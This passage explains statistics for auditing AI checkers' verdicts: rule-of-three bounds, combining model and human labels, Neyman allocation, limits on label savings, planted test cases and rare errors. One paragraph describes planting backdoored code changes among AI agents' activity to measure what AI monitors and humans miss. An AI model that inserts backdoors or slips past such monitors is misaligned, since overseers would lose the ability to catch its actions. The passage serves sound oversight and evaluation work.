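If n random audits find no errors, the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. At an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 audits with no errors, for example, the upper limit is about 1%.

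A limit of 1% may be less reassuring than it sounds, because in the running example it would allow up to 89 unflagged errors a day, more than the checkers let through. Even with 60 unflagged errors a day, there is a 13% chance that the first 300 audits find none. Ruling out that rate would take about 440 audits that find no errors, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000.

### Adding model labels to human ones

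Models can label every case, while people can label only a few. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, combines the two in a two-stage design. A model first rates all N cases. People then rate a random subsample, in which case i has a known selection probability πᵢ. If mᵢ is the human rating predicted from the model's rating and yᵢ is the actual human rating, the estimated average is

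(1/N) · [ sum of mᵢ over all cases + sum of (yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ over reviewed cases ]

The predictions provide a first estimate, and the human ratings correct it. Suppose another model predicts that 0.45% of all accepted answers are wrong. It predicts 12 errors in the 3,000 audited answers, but people find 20. The correction is 8/3,000, or 0.27 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.72%. The audits alone would give 0.67%. The combined estimate is higher because, by chance, the audited answers had a lower predicted error rate (0.40%) than accepted answers as a whole.

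Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The designer sets the selection probabilities, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not invalidate it.

Kim also works out how many human ratings the design needs. Let n* be the number that would give enough precision without a model, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the model predicts. Solving Kim's variance formula for the number of human ratings gives

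n = N · (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, the designer needs about 93 human ratings with 400 model ratings, or 65 with 2,000. Adding more model ratings cannot bring the number of human ratings needed below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

The designer has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and an overestimate leads to too few human reviews. R² may also be very low for unflagged errors. Both checkers accepted every unflagged answer, so their verdicts can't help predict which of those answers are wrong. Their confidence scores might help, or a third model might, but only if it detects errors that the first two missed.

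### Dividing audits among groups

Random selection doesn't have to give every case the same chance. Neyman allocation, a standard method in survey statistics, divides reviews among groups, or strata, in proportion to

number of cases × standard deviation of the verdicts

For right-or-wrong verdicts with error rate r, the standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)), so groups with higher error rates get more audits relative to their size. Suppose the accepted answers in the running example fall into two groups.

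| | Routine answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted per day | 7,859 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Audits in proportion to size | 89 | 11 |
| Audits with Neyman allocation | 67 | 33 |

With Neyman allocation, the 100 audits find about 1.5 errors a day instead of 0.7, and they estimate the total about as precisely as 150 audits chosen without regard to group. Routine answers still get two-thirds of the audits because there are so many of them. Unless the designer weights the two groups separately, the extra audits of long answers will make the system look worse than it is.

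The error rates are unknown at first, so the designer can start by allocating audits in proportion to group size and adjust as results arrive. Each group should keep a minimum number of audits, because if a small pilot finds no errors in a group, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula would assign it no further audits.

When dividing human labels among groups of cases, avoiding a bad division matters more than finding the best one. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, giving each group the same number of labels produced a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size cut this to 2.46 points, and Neyman allocation cut it to 2.41. The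 confidence scores were poorly calibrated, but this didn't bias the estimates because the simulations used the scores only to group the answers.

When a model also rates every case, the relevant standard deviation is that of the variation the model fails to predict. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 cases, where the model's R² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best design uses 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second. Selecting cases with the same probability in both groups would require about 101 ratings instead of 94, so the saving is modest. It never exceeded 12.9% in Kim's comparisons.

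Misses can be hard to find in a large group. In the tenth of Farahat's advertisements where remote work was rarest, the model left 3,536 unflagged, and employers had marked only 44 of those as remote. A random sample of 80 unflagged advertisements would contain about one of those 44. Farahat therefore sampled flagged and unflagged advertisements separately within each tenth. Even so, one audited unflagged advertisement could represent 300 others, so a single mistake by an auditor could noticeably change the result.

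### How many human labels a checker can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). A checker whose verdicts are correct no more often than the generator's outputs can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. The proof covers right-or-wrong verdicts, uniform random sampling, and every unbiased method of combining the labels.

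A checker can multiply the value of each human label by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and ground truth. This gives the same minimum as Kim's formula. Dorner and colleagues showed that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the checker is no more accurate than the generator. If the generator is nearly always right, a checker that accepts everything will agree with ground truth most of the time, but its verdicts carry no information.

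The limit applies to the running example, where the generator is right on 95% of answers and each checker's verdict is right on 94.25% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80). For one checker, ρ² is about 0.33 and the multiplier is 1.5. For estimating the generator's overall error rate, 1,000 human labels plus any number of that checker's verdicts are therefore about as useful as 1,500 human labels alone.

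In tests on exam questions and chatbot responses, Dorner and colleagues found multipliers below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The multiplier can be higher if checking is much easier than doing the task, or if the checker is better than the generator. If the checker makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

With some methods, using an AI checker can increase the number of human labels an audit needs. Choi and colleagues used human labels to measure a judge's error rates, then used those rates to correct its acceptance rate. Their method needed fewer human labels than a direct audit for only 6 of 56 pairings of models on one set of questions, and for none on another. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, 84% of its verdicts were right, but the method needed about four times as many human labels as a direct audit. The method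 divides by the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, so a small difference greatly magnifies any uncertainty. The estimator that Dorner and colleagues studied avoids this by giving an uninformative judge little weight.

### Planted cases

All these methods treat human verdicts as correct. A designer can test reviewers by planting cases with known answers in their queue. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs into images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. Airports use it to improve screeners' attention and to identify those who detect too few threats.

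Reviewers' mistakes matter more in audits than in the queue of disagreements because few unflagged answers are wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong answers and reject 2% of right ones. If about 20 of 3,000 audited answers were wrong, reviewers would report about 16 real errors and 60 false ones, so the designer would greatly overestimate the number of unflagged errors. A more careful second review of the 76 reported errors would remove most of the false ones.

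To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, the designer needs to plant answers known to be wrong among the audited cases. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, so the designer can divide the 16 real errors they confirmed by 0.8 to estimate that the audits contained 20. The catch rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. Planting correct answers would similarly measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

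Auditors should not know that both checkers accepted a case, because that knowledge might lead them to expect it to be right. Farahat found signs of a similar problem when a person labelled job advertisements. The relationship between the labels and pay was about three times as steep when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, though the difference could be due to chance.

Mixing audits with disagreements in one queue keeps reviewers from knowing which cases are audits and makes errors less rare. A queue of audits alone would contain 0.7% wrong answers, while a queue of 400 disagreements and 100 audits would contain about 12%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is there. But planting many errors may make reviewers more alert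 than usual, which would lead the designer to overestimate how many errors they normally catch.

Planted errors also need to resemble real ones. Some projected threat images look unrealistic, which may make them easier to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would have made the systems look better, and nobody knows how common omissions are among real errors. In the running example, the best errors to plant would be those that earlier audits found in unflagged cases, because both checkers have already missed them.

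Planted flaws can test a whole system as well as its reviewers. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, throughout agents' activity and measuring the share that both AI monitors and people miss.

### Errors that audits miss

An audit can't find an error that its reviewers would also make. If everyone misreads the shop's return policy in the same way, reviewers will approve the same wrong answers as the checkers. Planted cases don't solve this, because someone has to know the right answer to plant one. Ground truth from another source can expose such errors, but it can also be wrong. In 86% of the cases where Farahat's model appeared to have flagged a job as remote by mistake, the text of the advertisement supported the flag,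 and the employer's own entry was wrong.

Random audits are also a poor way to find very rare errors. Wang (2026) proved in *The Verification Tax* that no method can detect miscalibration in a sample expected to contain fewer than about one error, so better models are harder to audit. Suppose one catastrophic answer gets past both checkers every ten days. With 100 audits a day, reviewers would find one about every two and a half years. Even if a full year of audits found none, as many as five a week could still be getting past the checkers. To prevent such errors, the designer has to identify the actions that could cause a catastrophe and require approval before any of them runs.
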